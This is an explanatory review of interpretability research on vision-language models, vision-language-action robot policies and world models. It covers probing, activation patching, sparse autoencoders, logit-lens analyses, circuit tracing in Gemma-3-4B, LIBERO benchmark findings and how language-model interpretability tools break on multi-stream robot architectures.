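# Interpretability of vision-language models and embodied agents with world models

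## What are these systems, and what does it mean to interpret them?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers try to find out what information the network's internal numbers carry and which of those numbers determine the output. They developed their methods mostly on language models, which take in and produce text, and now apply them to networks that also take in images and, in the case of robots, produce movements.

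A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A robot policy is a function from what a robot observes to what it does next. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, usually built from a VLM, that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. A world model predicts how the state of an environment changes, given the current state and the action taken, if any. A world-action model (WAM) is a robot policy, usually built on a video generator, that learns to predict future observations as well as actions.

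*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the name VLA to RT-2, a 2023 Google model that was trained on robot and web data together and wrote robot actions as text tokens. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes a language model that only chooses among ready-made skills. This definition would also exclude Google's Gemini 4 models for robotics, released in October and November 2026, which control an arm by writing and running code. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters.

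### One task, from pixels to movement

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) opens with a robot arm told to put a can of alphabet soup into a basket. The path from that instruction to a movement is easiest to follow in π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). Its backbone is PaliGemma, an open VLM with three billion parameters.

An encoder cuts each camera picture into square patches and computes a vector for each patch. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. A projection layer then maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for words, and the results are called visual tokens. An instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" becomes about a dozen word tokens. π0 receives two or three pictures at a time, plus the angles of the robot's joints.

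All these tokens pass through a transformer, a stack of layers that keeps one running vector per token. This running vector is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the update at each layer as

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token separately. After some layers, the vector at a patch showing the can may therefore also carry information from the word "soup". The numbers at a given layer and token, for a given input, are called activations, and nearly all interpretability work starts from them. Since every layer only adds to the stream, researchers can also split the final vector into contributions from separate components.

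The action expert, a second, smaller transformer with 300 million parameters, attends to the VLM's activations and produces the movement. *π0.5* (2025) specifies that in the successor model, the expert attends to the VLM but no VLM token attends to the expert. The expert's information about the can, the basket and the sentence has to come through this attention, which makes it an obvious place to intervene.

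The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated all at once. π0 outputs 50 actions per chunk, which is one second of motion at its top rate of 50 actions per second. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. A small error in one chunk shifts the arm's position, which changes the next pictures.

### Tokens or flow

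Models turn internal vectors into actions in two main ways. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model with a similar design, use discrete tokens. An action for one arm is often seven numbers, six for the pose of the gripper and one for its opening. If the range from −1 to 1 is divided into 200 bins of width 0.01, a sideways movement of 0.437 falls into bin 144. The model outputs the symbol for bin 144 just as it would output a word, and the robot's software converts the symbol back to the middle of the bin, 0.435. The output layer of the language model needs no change. This method is slow because the model outputs tokens one at a time, and a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each would take 350 tokens. Some later models compress the chunk before converting it to tokens.

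π0 uses flow matching instead. The action expert starts with random noise in all fifty action slots and refines the noise into a movement over ten steps. To train it, the developers take a demonstrated chunk A and a noise sample ε and mix them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation, and learns to output the velocity A − ε, which points from the noise to the demonstration. (Black and colleagues print this target with the opposite sign, but their sampling rule adds the velocity, so the target must be A − ε.) To generate a movement, the expert computes a velocity and adds a tenth of it to the noisy chunk. It does this ten times, recomputing the velocity at each new point. For example, if a single number has noise −0.6 and demonstrated value 0.4, the velocity is 1.0, and the number reaches −0.3 after three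 steps and 0.4 after ten.

At run time there is no demonstration to aim at, so the network relies on a learned average over the movements that fit the scene and the half-finished chunk. Suppose half of the demonstrators passed a ketchup bottle on the left and half on the right. The first velocities point between the two routes, but once the chunk has drifted to one side, most of the movements that still fit it lie on that side, and the later velocities follow them. A network that predicted the chunk in one pass by plain regression would risk averaging the two routes and steering into the bottle. Some VLAs still use regression because it is the fastest option. Flow matching is slower because it needs repeated passes, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes. π0 limits the delay by running the VLM once per chunk and repeating only the expert. Because the expert runs at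 every denoising step, each of its activations belongs to a particular step as well as to a layer and a token.

A single model can also use both methods. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a VLA whose backbone learns to predict discrete action tokens while a larger expert learns by flow matching. The expert's training signal is blocked from altering the backbone.

### What counts as a world model

Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term *world model* "remains surprisingly ambiguous". Under a workable core definition, a world model has two parts. An encoder φ turns the history h of observations and actions into a compact latent state z = φ(h). A transition function then gives the probability p(z′ | z, a) of each next latent state z′, given the current state z and an action a.

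Suppose the latent state held the height of the gripper, the height of the can, and whether the gripper is closed around the can. From (0 cm, 0 cm, closed), the action "up 3 cm" should lead to (3 cm, 3 cm, closed). From (0 cm, 0 cm, open), it should lead to (3 cm, 0 cm, open). A transition function that gets both cases right has captured that a closed gripper carries the can along. In a trained model, the latent state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and someone has to find out whether they encode anything like "closed". Low prediction error does not guarantee that they do. Zhu points out that if an encoder maps every scene to the same constant, the next state is perfectly predictable but contains no useful information.

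The term "world model" is also used more loosely for any internal representation of the current state, which causes a good deal of confusion. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this use from the predictive sense used in reinforcement learning. The best-known example of the looser use is Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game. Researchers found the current position of the board in its activations. In the soup task, "the can is 17 cm from the left edge" is a representation of the state, while "if the gripper pushes right by 5 cm, the can will be at 22 cm" is a prediction from a transition function. A network could represent the can's current position very accurately and still be unable to predict where a push would move it. Much of the evidence that a policy "has a world model" shows only that it represents the current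 state.

Some video models make a weaker kind of prediction, continuing a clip without receiving any action as input. Such a model averages over what people or robots tended to do in its training videos. It may have learned a lot about how cans fall, but it offers no direct way to compare two candidate pushes.

| System | Takes in | Produces | Explicit prediction of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
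| VLM (PaliGemma) | Images, text | Text | None |
| VLA (OpenVLA, π0) | Images, instruction, often joint angles | Actions, usually in chunks | Usually none |
| WAM (DreamZero, Cosmos Policy) | Images, instruction | Actions and future observations | Yes, though a given model need not accept an arbitrary action and predict its result |
| Model-based agent (MuZero, Dreamer) | Observations, such as a game screen | Actions | Yes, for each action |

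The agents in the last row are the clearest cases. MuZero, which plays board and video games, searches through a tree of futures generated by its learned transition function. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rollouts, which are runs that take place only inside the world model. WAMs differ in whether they predict the future before the action, after it, or together with it. The entry "usually none" for VLAs covers only what their designers built in. A network trained purely to act might still have learned a transition function.

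### The basic tools

A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. To find out whether a layer carries the position of the can, they collect activations from many scenes, take the true positions from the simulator, and fit weights that predict position from the activations. If an activation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the fitted weights are (3, 1, 4) with a constant of 10, the probe's estimate is 6 − 1 + 2 + 10 = 17 cm. If such estimates are accurate on new scenes, the layer carries the position in a form that a linear function can extract. The can's position has to vary across the new scenes, because if it were always near 17 cm, a constant guess would be just as accurate.

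Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run and measures how the output changes. For example, a robot arm moves 4 cm to the left with the instruction "soup" and 4 cm to the right with "ketchup" in the same scene. A researcher repeats the ketchup run but inserts the activations from the soup run at one layer. If the arm now moves 2 cm to the left, the patch has shifted it by 6 of a possible 8 cm, so that layer carries three quarters of the difference. A related method, ablation, sets the activation to zero or to an average value. Zhang and colleagues call these interventions the gold standard for locating a mechanism, but say their main drawback is the amount of computation, since every site needs its own pass through the network. Robots require even more computation when the outcome of interest is a whole rollout, which is one full run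 of the policy. Grant and colleagues record activations through an entire successful episode and insert them at every time step of another.

A single number in an activation seldom has a single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these features. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction and four of the second reproduce the activation exactly, with a penalty of 7. Five units of the third also reproduce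 it exactly, with a penalty of 5, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then look at which scenes activate the feature and give it a name, such as "gripper near object". The name is a guess until an intervention supports it. In practice, the reconstruction is also imperfect, and small errors can grow when the rewritten activation is fed back into the network.

Steering adds a vector to the activations at run time to change behaviour in a chosen way. Suppose the average activation is (2.0, 1.0) in rollouts where the arm moves fast and (1.0, 1.0) where it moves slowly. The difference, (1.0, 0.0), is a candidate direction for speed. Adding three times this vector to an activation of (1.5, 0.2) gives (4.5, 0.2). If the arm speeds up, the direction has some causal influence on speed. But if the first number never exceeds 2.5 in ordinary operation, the network is now in a state that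 did not occur in training, and an odd movement may mean that steering has disrupted its computation. Adding a random vector instead is a sensible control.

### Information a network carries and information it uses

Probing tests whether information can be read from an activation, while patching tests whether later computation uses it. Most disputes about evidence in this field stem from this difference. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 when the instruction names the soup and −1 when it names the ketchup, and the second is the position of the nearest can. The next layer computes the sideways movement as 0 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second. A probe on the first number identifies the instruction without error, but patching that number changes nothing because no later computation depends on it.

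Trained networks come close to this. In the five VLAs that Grant and colleagues examined, linear probes easily recover the instruction from the activations, but in four of them the instruction influences the actions less than the image does whenever the scene alone shows what to do. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) recounts a similar problem in VLMs, called "seeing but not believing", in which a model may register the relevant part of a picture internally but not make full use of it in its answer.

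Negative results can also mislead. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear or scattered form, even though later layers can still use it. A patch can fail because the network holds a second copy of the same information elsewhere. There is a formal theory of what one can conclude from an intervention, which starts with identifying the variable the patch is supposed to change.

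### LIBERO, the common test bed

Most of the experiments on VLAs run in LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots learn one task after another. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the simulated arm. The simulator checks logical conditions to determine whether the robot has succeeded. For the soup task, the condition is In(soup, basket), and the episode ends once it is true.

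The tasks are grouped into suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and only the instruction specifies which one to move. LIBERO-Object, which includes the soup task, varies the object. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and varies what the robot has to do with them. Each of these three suites has ten tasks. The remaining hundred tasks are more mixed, and VLA papers mostly use ten long ones, called LIBERO-Long, along with the three suites, for a total of 40 tasks.

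This design affects what we can conclude from a success rate. Grant and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, an empty instruction. Its success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 98.8% to 12%, as expected, because the scene there looks the same for every task. On LIBERO-Object it fell only from 99.2% to 96%, so a policy can evidently complete nearly all of that suite without an instruction.

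Leading models now score around 97% or 98% on LIBERO, so the scores do little to distinguish them. The scores also reveal little about how the models succeed. Kadam and Parsa cite LIBERO-PRO, a variant of the benchmark that moves the objects slightly from their training positions. OpenVLA and π0, which both scored above 90% on the original tasks, dropped to 0% on this variant. When Grant and colleagues moved the basket five centimetres to the left in the soup task, the policy put the soup on the floor.

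## What happens to an image inside a vision-language model?

Most VLAs get their image processing from a VLM, so explaining how a robot policy uses an image has to start with the VLM. VLMs are also easier to study than robot policies because they output a word, and researchers can check whether an intervention changed that word with a single pass through the network.

In an early landmark study, Goh and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, contains multimodal neurons. These are single units that respond to the same concept in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. CLIP produces no text, but developers later attached such encoders to language models. This raised the question of how a network trained on words processes vectors that come from a picture.

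### Which tokens carry an object

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM that uses CLIP's encoder and turns each picture into 576 visual tokens. They replaced some of these tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other images, then checked whether the model could still identify a small object. Because a model can often guess an object from its surroundings, they kept only pictures in which the model failed once noise covered the object. The percentages below give the share of correct answers that became wrong.

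| Tokens replaced | Average number | "Describe the image" | "Is there a …?" | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The same, plus adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Patches with the largest estimated effect on the answer | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the information the model needs to name a small object is therefore at the object's patches and those directly around them. The neighbouring patches probably matter because the encoder's attention has already mixed information between adjacent patches. Neo and colleagues also tested the rival idea that a few background tokens with unusually large vectors summarize the whole image. Replacing those tokens changed at most 5% of LLaVA-1.5's answers.

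### Reading visual tokens as words

The logit lens is the usual tool for finding out what a visual token contains. A language model picks its next word by multiplying the final vector at the last position by an output matrix. This matrix has one row per vocabulary item and gives each item a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, or from a position where the model never produces a word, such as a visual token.

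Suppose each vector has two numbers and the matrix rows are (2, 1) for "plate", (1, 2) for "white" and (−1, 1) for "the". At layer 5, a patch of a white plate has the activation (−1, 0.5). The scores are −1.5 for "plate", 0 for "white" and 1.5 for "the", so the top word is "the". At layer 20, the activation is (2, 1) and the scores are 5, 4 and −1, so the top word is "plate", followed by "white".

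Real models show the same pattern, with sensible words appearing mostly from the middle layers on. In LLaVA-1.5, the match with the object's name was best around layer 26 of 33. Even at that layer, Neo and colleagues found that only 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to the right name, and in Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%. Some other patches decoded to more specific words, such as "diam" (for "diamond") and "cross" on a patterned sweater.

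*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that figures like these are low in large part because the logit lens misses nameable content in the patches. The logit lens compares every layer with the output vocabulary, which suits only the last layers. LatentLens instead compares each visual token with the activations that words produce in real sentences, at several layers. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through each language model, stored the activations, and looked up the nearest ones for each visual token. On average across 15 VLMs and all layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% with the logit lens.

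GPT-5 judged the results by a generous criterion. It accepted a token if at least one of five returned words fitted the patch, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the picture. The same criterion applied to both methods, so the gap between them is still informative. Krojer and colleagues also found that the logit lens can return something other than the content of a patch. Given a picture of the written word "couch", it could return "potato", a plausible next word.

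Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens entering the language model already resemble text activations from its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. This helps explain why a small projection layer is enough to connect an encoder to a language model whose weights stay fixed. They did not test whether the descriptions they retrieved affect the model's answers.

Some visual properties, such as being in the upper left corner of the picture, have no natural single word, and a robot needs information about position at least as much as it needs object names. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) searched for such properties with independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions in a set of vectors without using labels. The study applied it to the visual tokens of 740 photographs in Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, then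 checked which patches scored highest on each direction. Some directions corresponded to an object category such as zebras, others to a region of the picture, and a few to a colour. In Qwen3-VL, directions for position became much more common in the deeper layers, while directions for objects became rarer. The study did not intervene on any of these directions, so we don't know whether the models use them.

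Colour and texture also appear early in the encoder, before the language model receives anything. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cut off LLaVA-1.5's encoder after each layer in turn, passed the result through the projection layer to the language model, and applied the logit lens there. Words for attributes, such as "fur" and "yellow", increased from encoder layer 5 and peaked around layer 15, after which object names such as "bear" replaced them. The earliest layers produced some nonsense words, perhaps partly because the projection layer was trained only on the encoder's final output. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that the projection should cope with earlier layers because the final output is a sum that includes their contributions.

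### How the information reaches the answer

The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, and information from the picture can reach that token only through attention. Researchers can therefore cut a route by blocking attention between two groups of tokens. In an attention knockout, they add minus infinity to the chosen attention scores before the softmax, which converts scores into weights that sum to one. This removes the blocked inputs but also amplifies the rest. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and blocking the first connection changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

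When Neo and colleagues blocked the final token in LLaVA-1.5 from attending to the object's patches and their neighbours, performance on 100 questions fell to 67% of its normal level. This suggested that the final token takes information directly from the picture. Other knockout studies concluded instead that the information travels through the words of the question.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that both routes exist. They paired pictures with different answers to the same question. While the model processed picture A, they inserted activations from the run on picture B at the image tokens, the question tokens or the final token. They scored each insertion by how far it moved the probability of B's answer towards its value in the run on B.

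In one version they patched the question tokens at all layers, so these carried B's content while the image tokens still carried A's. The model's answer then shows which group the final token relies on. The table gives this result for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural photographs, next to the effect of two knockouts. "Relations" questions are about where one object is relative to another, and "localisation" questions are about where an object is in the picture.

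| Task | Answers that follow the patched question tokens | Accuracy change, image-to-final attention blocked | Accuracy change, image-to-question attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relations | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Localisation | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

In recognition, the final token takes its information almost entirely from the image tokens, yet blocking this route does no harm because the question tokens also hold the information. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise but inserted question-token activations from the original run, the model still recognised 81.9% of the objects in photographs and all of the synthetic shapes. A knockout, which blocks a connection, measures what the model can do without it. If a second route takes over, performance barely drops, however heavily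 the model normally uses the first.

The route also depends on details of the task. Localisation used the direct route on synthetic pictures with a single shape, but went through the question tokens on photographs. Recognition also shifted towards the question tokens when the model was given a list of possible answers. The main findings held in InternVL3.5-4B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and larger Qwen3-VL models.

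The patching test is also imperfect, because it gives the model two contradictory signals, which never happens in ordinary use. It shows which signal determines the output when they conflict, but the other may still contribute when they agree. However, every inserted activation comes from a normal run, so patching gives more trustworthy evidence about normal use than a knockout does.

### Many heads, each with a small part

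Attention in each layer has several parallel units called heads, each with its own attention weights. In language models, researchers have explained some behaviours by finding a few important heads. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in a simple task, naming the main object in a picture. They cut off the image information in one head at a time. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score.

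They then disabled many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear model,

predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …,

where x is 1 for an intact head and 0 for a disabled one. Suppose two heads carry the same information and either one is enough. The score is 1 if at least one is intact and 0 otherwise. Disabling either head alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. Over all four combinations, however, the average score is 1 with the first head intact and 0.5 without it, so the regression assigns 0.5 to each head. In the ten VLMs that Kim and colleagues examined, this simple model explained more than 77% of the variance in the score on average. Larger models had more redundant heads.

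A head's estimated importance did not correlate significantly with how much it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Attention heat maps are therefore weak evidence about which heads matter. They are somewhat better evidence about which patches matter, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kim and colleagues also found a few important patches in the background, which qualifies the earlier result that object information is local.

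Their work may also help explain why some knockouts have so little effect. The image information went to the final token and to the label that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and hardly at all to the words of the question. When they let only the final token and the label receive image information, the model kept 97.7% of its score. If a knockout covers only the final token, image information can still pass through the label. Salazar and colleagues left such formatting tokens unblocked, and suggest this as one reason why cutting the link from the question to the final token reduced accuracy so little.

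### How the model represents where things are

How a model represents location is especially important for a robot arm, which has to reach the right place. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) began with pictures of three coloured squares in a row and questions such as which colour is to the left of the green square. In one run, the correct answer was red, the colour of the leftmost square, and the rightmost square was blue. In a second run, with other colours, the correct answer was black, the colour of the rightmost square. They copied the final token's activation from the second run into the first. If the activation carries the colour, the answer in the first run should become "black". If it carries only the position, the answer should become "blue", the colour of the rightmost square in the first picture.

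In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching at layers up to 19 had no effect. Patching at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to "blue", and patching from layer 23 on changed it to "black". The model thus first determines which position the question refers to and then retrieves the colour found there. The same sequence appeared in all five VLMs tested.

The position information could come from the encoder or from the language model. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual tokens as they enter the language model, and the probes identified an object's place in the row almost perfectly. The same probes' predictions for the background formed vertical or horizontal stripes, so even empty patches carry information about the layout. But in most of these pictures the objects sat at fixed places, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a patch's column. A stronger test, swapping activations between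 pictures, led them to conclude that the encoder is the main source. The language model adds its own position code at the object's tokens, but this code matters mostly when the encoder's signal is degraded or missing. Amplifying the encoder's position signal across all image tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' previous errors on spatial questions about photographs.

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, in which spatial reasoning happens at the words in the text. The researchers found that VLMs attach a "spatial ID", a vector that encodes an object's location, to the activation of the object's word. Changing this vector changed the model's answers about where the object was.

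The two accounts may describe different tasks. Salazar and colleagues point out that Kang and colleagues asked whether one object is to the left or right of another, which requires comparing two locations. Cui and colleagues asked for the colour of an object at a given location, which Salazar and colleagues consider closer to recognition. In Salazar and colleagues' own experiments, information passed through the question tokens when the task involved relations, but not when it involved recognition. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) looks for location codes at both sites in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. To separate location from appearance, it subtracts from each object's activation the average for all objects with the same attribute. For a red object, this leaves whatever distinguishes it from other red objects, including its location.

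### A traced circuit in Gemma-3-4B

Patching shows which tokens and layers matter, but not what the model computes there. Circuit tracing is an attempt to break that computation into named steps. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method from language models to Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that represents each image with 256 visual tokens.

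The method depends on transcoders. Whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, a transcoder takes the input of a layer's feed-forward part and learns to reproduce that part's output, using only a few active features:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), output = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and Yang and colleagues kept only the 48 largest features in z. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers and replaced the original feed-forward parts with them. This produced a replacement model, an approximate copy of Gemma built from inspectable features.

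For a given prompt, they then compute how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t:

contribution = a_s × w, with w = d_s · J e_t.

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, d_s is its decoder vector and e_t is the encoder vector of the target feature. J describes how the layers in between transmit a vector, with attention weights and other nonlinear parts fixed at their values for this prompt. Suppose J leaves vectors unchanged, d_s is (1, 0) and e_t is (0.5, 2). Then w is 0.5, and a source feature with activation 4 contributes 2.0 to the target's input. If the only other contribution is 0.3 from another feature, the total input is 2.3.

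Transcoders are imperfect, so the graph also includes an error node for each difference between the original output and the transcoder's output. If an error node added 0.4, the input would be 2.7, and the features would leave about 15% of it unexplained.

In one case, Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma processes a picture of a hand with six fingers. When asked for the number of fingers, Gemma answered "5", and the score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The researchers found a direct path from the image, through features for the sight of a hand and for the number five, to the answer. They found no feature for six objects, although they had found features for groups of three in other pictures. The sight of a hand seems to activate "five" without any counting.

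This explanation is plausible, but the graph cannot show why the sixth finger has no effect. The encoder may not represent the finger, or the language model may not use the information. Or the dictionary may lack a feature for six, in which case the information would end up in an error node.

Yang and colleagues tested some circuits by changing feature activations. To set a feature to a chosen value, they multiplied its decoder vector by the difference between the new and old activations and added the result to the residual stream. In one test, they gave the model a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the features they had found using a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth-related concepts.

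The test supports a causal role for these features in the replacement model. All the interventions ran on that model, so they don't show whether the original Gemma would respond in the same way. The results are also qualitative, with no success rates over many pictures. People grouped and named the features by hand, so another team might draw a different circuit from the same graph.

Fixing the attention weights limits the analysis more for pictures than for short texts. The graph shows what information moves from a patch to a word, but not why the model attended to that patch. In a scene with two identical bowls, picking the right patch may be most of the task.

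### Right information, wrong answer

When a model makes an error, as in the six-finger case, it may lack the visual information, or it may have the information and fail to use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often each happens.

Suppose a traffic light is red and the model answers "green". Veikherman and colleagues apply the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the traffic light's outline and check how "red" ranks against other colour words at each layer. If "red" ranks above six of eight competing colours, the score is 0.75. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers and decides whether evidence for "red" is present. Another probe checks whether the model has located the object. The error counts as "encoded but unused" only if the classifier and the probe are both positive. In both models the visual tokens come before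 the question, so their activations depend only on the picture.

On about 6,000 photographs with questions about colour, material and shape, this category accounted for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

A probe can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found no evidence. They assume that the probe would come up negative at least this often if the information were truly missing. The lower bound is

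1 − (negative rate on the original errors) / (negative rate after adding noise).

If the probe is negative for 16% of errors on the original pictures and for 64% after noise is added, at least 1 − 16/64 = 75% of errors occur even though the model encoded the information. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These bounds hold only if the assumption does, and it would fail if the probe could often guess a colour from the type of object, since noise hides the object as well as its colour.

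Veikherman and colleagues found independent support by increasing the attention from all text tokens to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference is in the predicted direction, but about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained, so too little attention to the object's region is at most part of the problem.

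In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose another cause. Training pushes visual tokens towards the region of activation space that text occupies, and they argue that this introduces statistical patterns from language, such as the association between cups and dining tables. They computed the main directions along which caption tokens vary and removed these directions from the visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the share of present objects that the captions mentioned also fell slightly, from 77.9% to 75.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, with no drop in the share of present objects mentioned.

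Linear probes for object categories also became more accurate after the removal. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the remaining visual information must have been there before but was hard to extract with a linear probe. Saini and colleagues suggest that it is also hard for the language model to use.

### Predicting physical change

All these experiments concern what a picture shows at one moment. A world model in the predictive sense must also predict what an action would change. Most tests of this ability in VLMs examine only the models' answers.

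*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, built from six simulators, that tests perception of the current state separately from prediction of the next one. In the prediction tasks, the model is shown a state, told an action, and asked to choose the picture that shows the result. The wrong options show real outcomes of a different action, or of the same action from a different starting state, so the model can't eliminate them by looking for unnatural images. If a robot pushes a cube to the left, one wrong option might show the cube after a push to the right.

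The best model in the main comparison, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. In one simulator, its predictions were 95.3% accurate for dropped objects but close to chance for pushed ones. In another, its accuracy for dropped objects was only 59.2%, though a general understanding of falling should have carried over better. On multi-step navigation, the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 90% for people.

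Poor perception explains little of this gap. Gao and colleagues repeated some of the tests using only examples where the model had perceived the starting state correctly. Across four models, accuracy rose by at most about four points, and in several cases it fell.

These models are now old, and newer ones were already better when the benchmark came out. On a sample of the tasks, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81% to 85% on navigation in a driving simulator, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 98% for people. The benchmark's scores are therefore more useful for showing how to separate seeing from predicting than for judging what current VLMs can do.

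A correct choice can also come from a wrong prediction. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asked seven VLMs to write down the initial state, the change, the resulting state and the answer, then checked whether these were physically consistent. For mid-tier models, 35% of the correct answers came with a physically invalid description. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how well such models predict. But a written description may differ from the computation that produced the answer. When the description is invalid, the model could have guessed the answer, or it could have made a sound prediction and described it badly. Distinguishing these cases would require finding the predicted state in the activations and changing it.

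## Which language-model methods break on robot policies, and how are they repaired?

Researchers built most interpretability tools for transformers that write text, and these tools rely on properties that robot policies often lack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, lists seven of these properties, including one residual stream, one output matrix that turns activations into words, layers that are all alike, one forward pass per output, and a target token that a researcher can check. It sorts vision-language-action models (VLAs) into seven architecture types and finds that a VLA lacks between two and six of these properties, depending on its design. The tools still return plausible numbers for VLAs, but researchers can't interpret them as they would for a language model.

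### Several streams and several kinds of layer

OpenVLA-OFT is structured much like a text model, since images, instruction and actions share one stack of 32 layers. π0.5 has two streams, one in the VLM and one in the action expert. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 has three parts in sequence: a VLM, four layers that process the VLM's output, and a 16-layer transformer that generates the actions.

In a language model, the final vector is a sum that includes each layer's output, so researchers can compute how much each layer adds to a word's score. In π0.5, the VLM's layers affect the actions only through attention, and their outputs are never added to the action expert's stream. Breaking down the expert's final vector in the same way therefore covers the expert's own layers but leaves out the VLM. Researchers have to study each stream separately, along with the attention that connects them.

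Even inserting an activation can fail. Researchers usually do it with a hook, code that overwrites a layer's output whenever the program calls that layer. SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, calls the parts of each layer directly and skips the usual layer function, so a hook on that function has no effect on the policy. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that the layer is unimportant. Grant and colleagues had a similar problem with ACT, a small policy without language input. Swapping activations between tasks left its actions unchanged down to the last bit, and they don't treat this as evidence about ACT.

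For SmolVLA, they hook the feed-forward part of each layer instead. This works, but it makes comparisons between models uneven. Zeroing any one layer reduces the success of X-VLA, another small VLA, to 0%, while SmolVLA keeps 19% to 77%, depending on the suite. But zeroing a layer in X-VLA also erases everything the earlier layers added to the residual stream, while in SmolVLA it removes only that layer's feed-forward contribution. The difference in success is therefore not evidence that SmolVLA is more robust.

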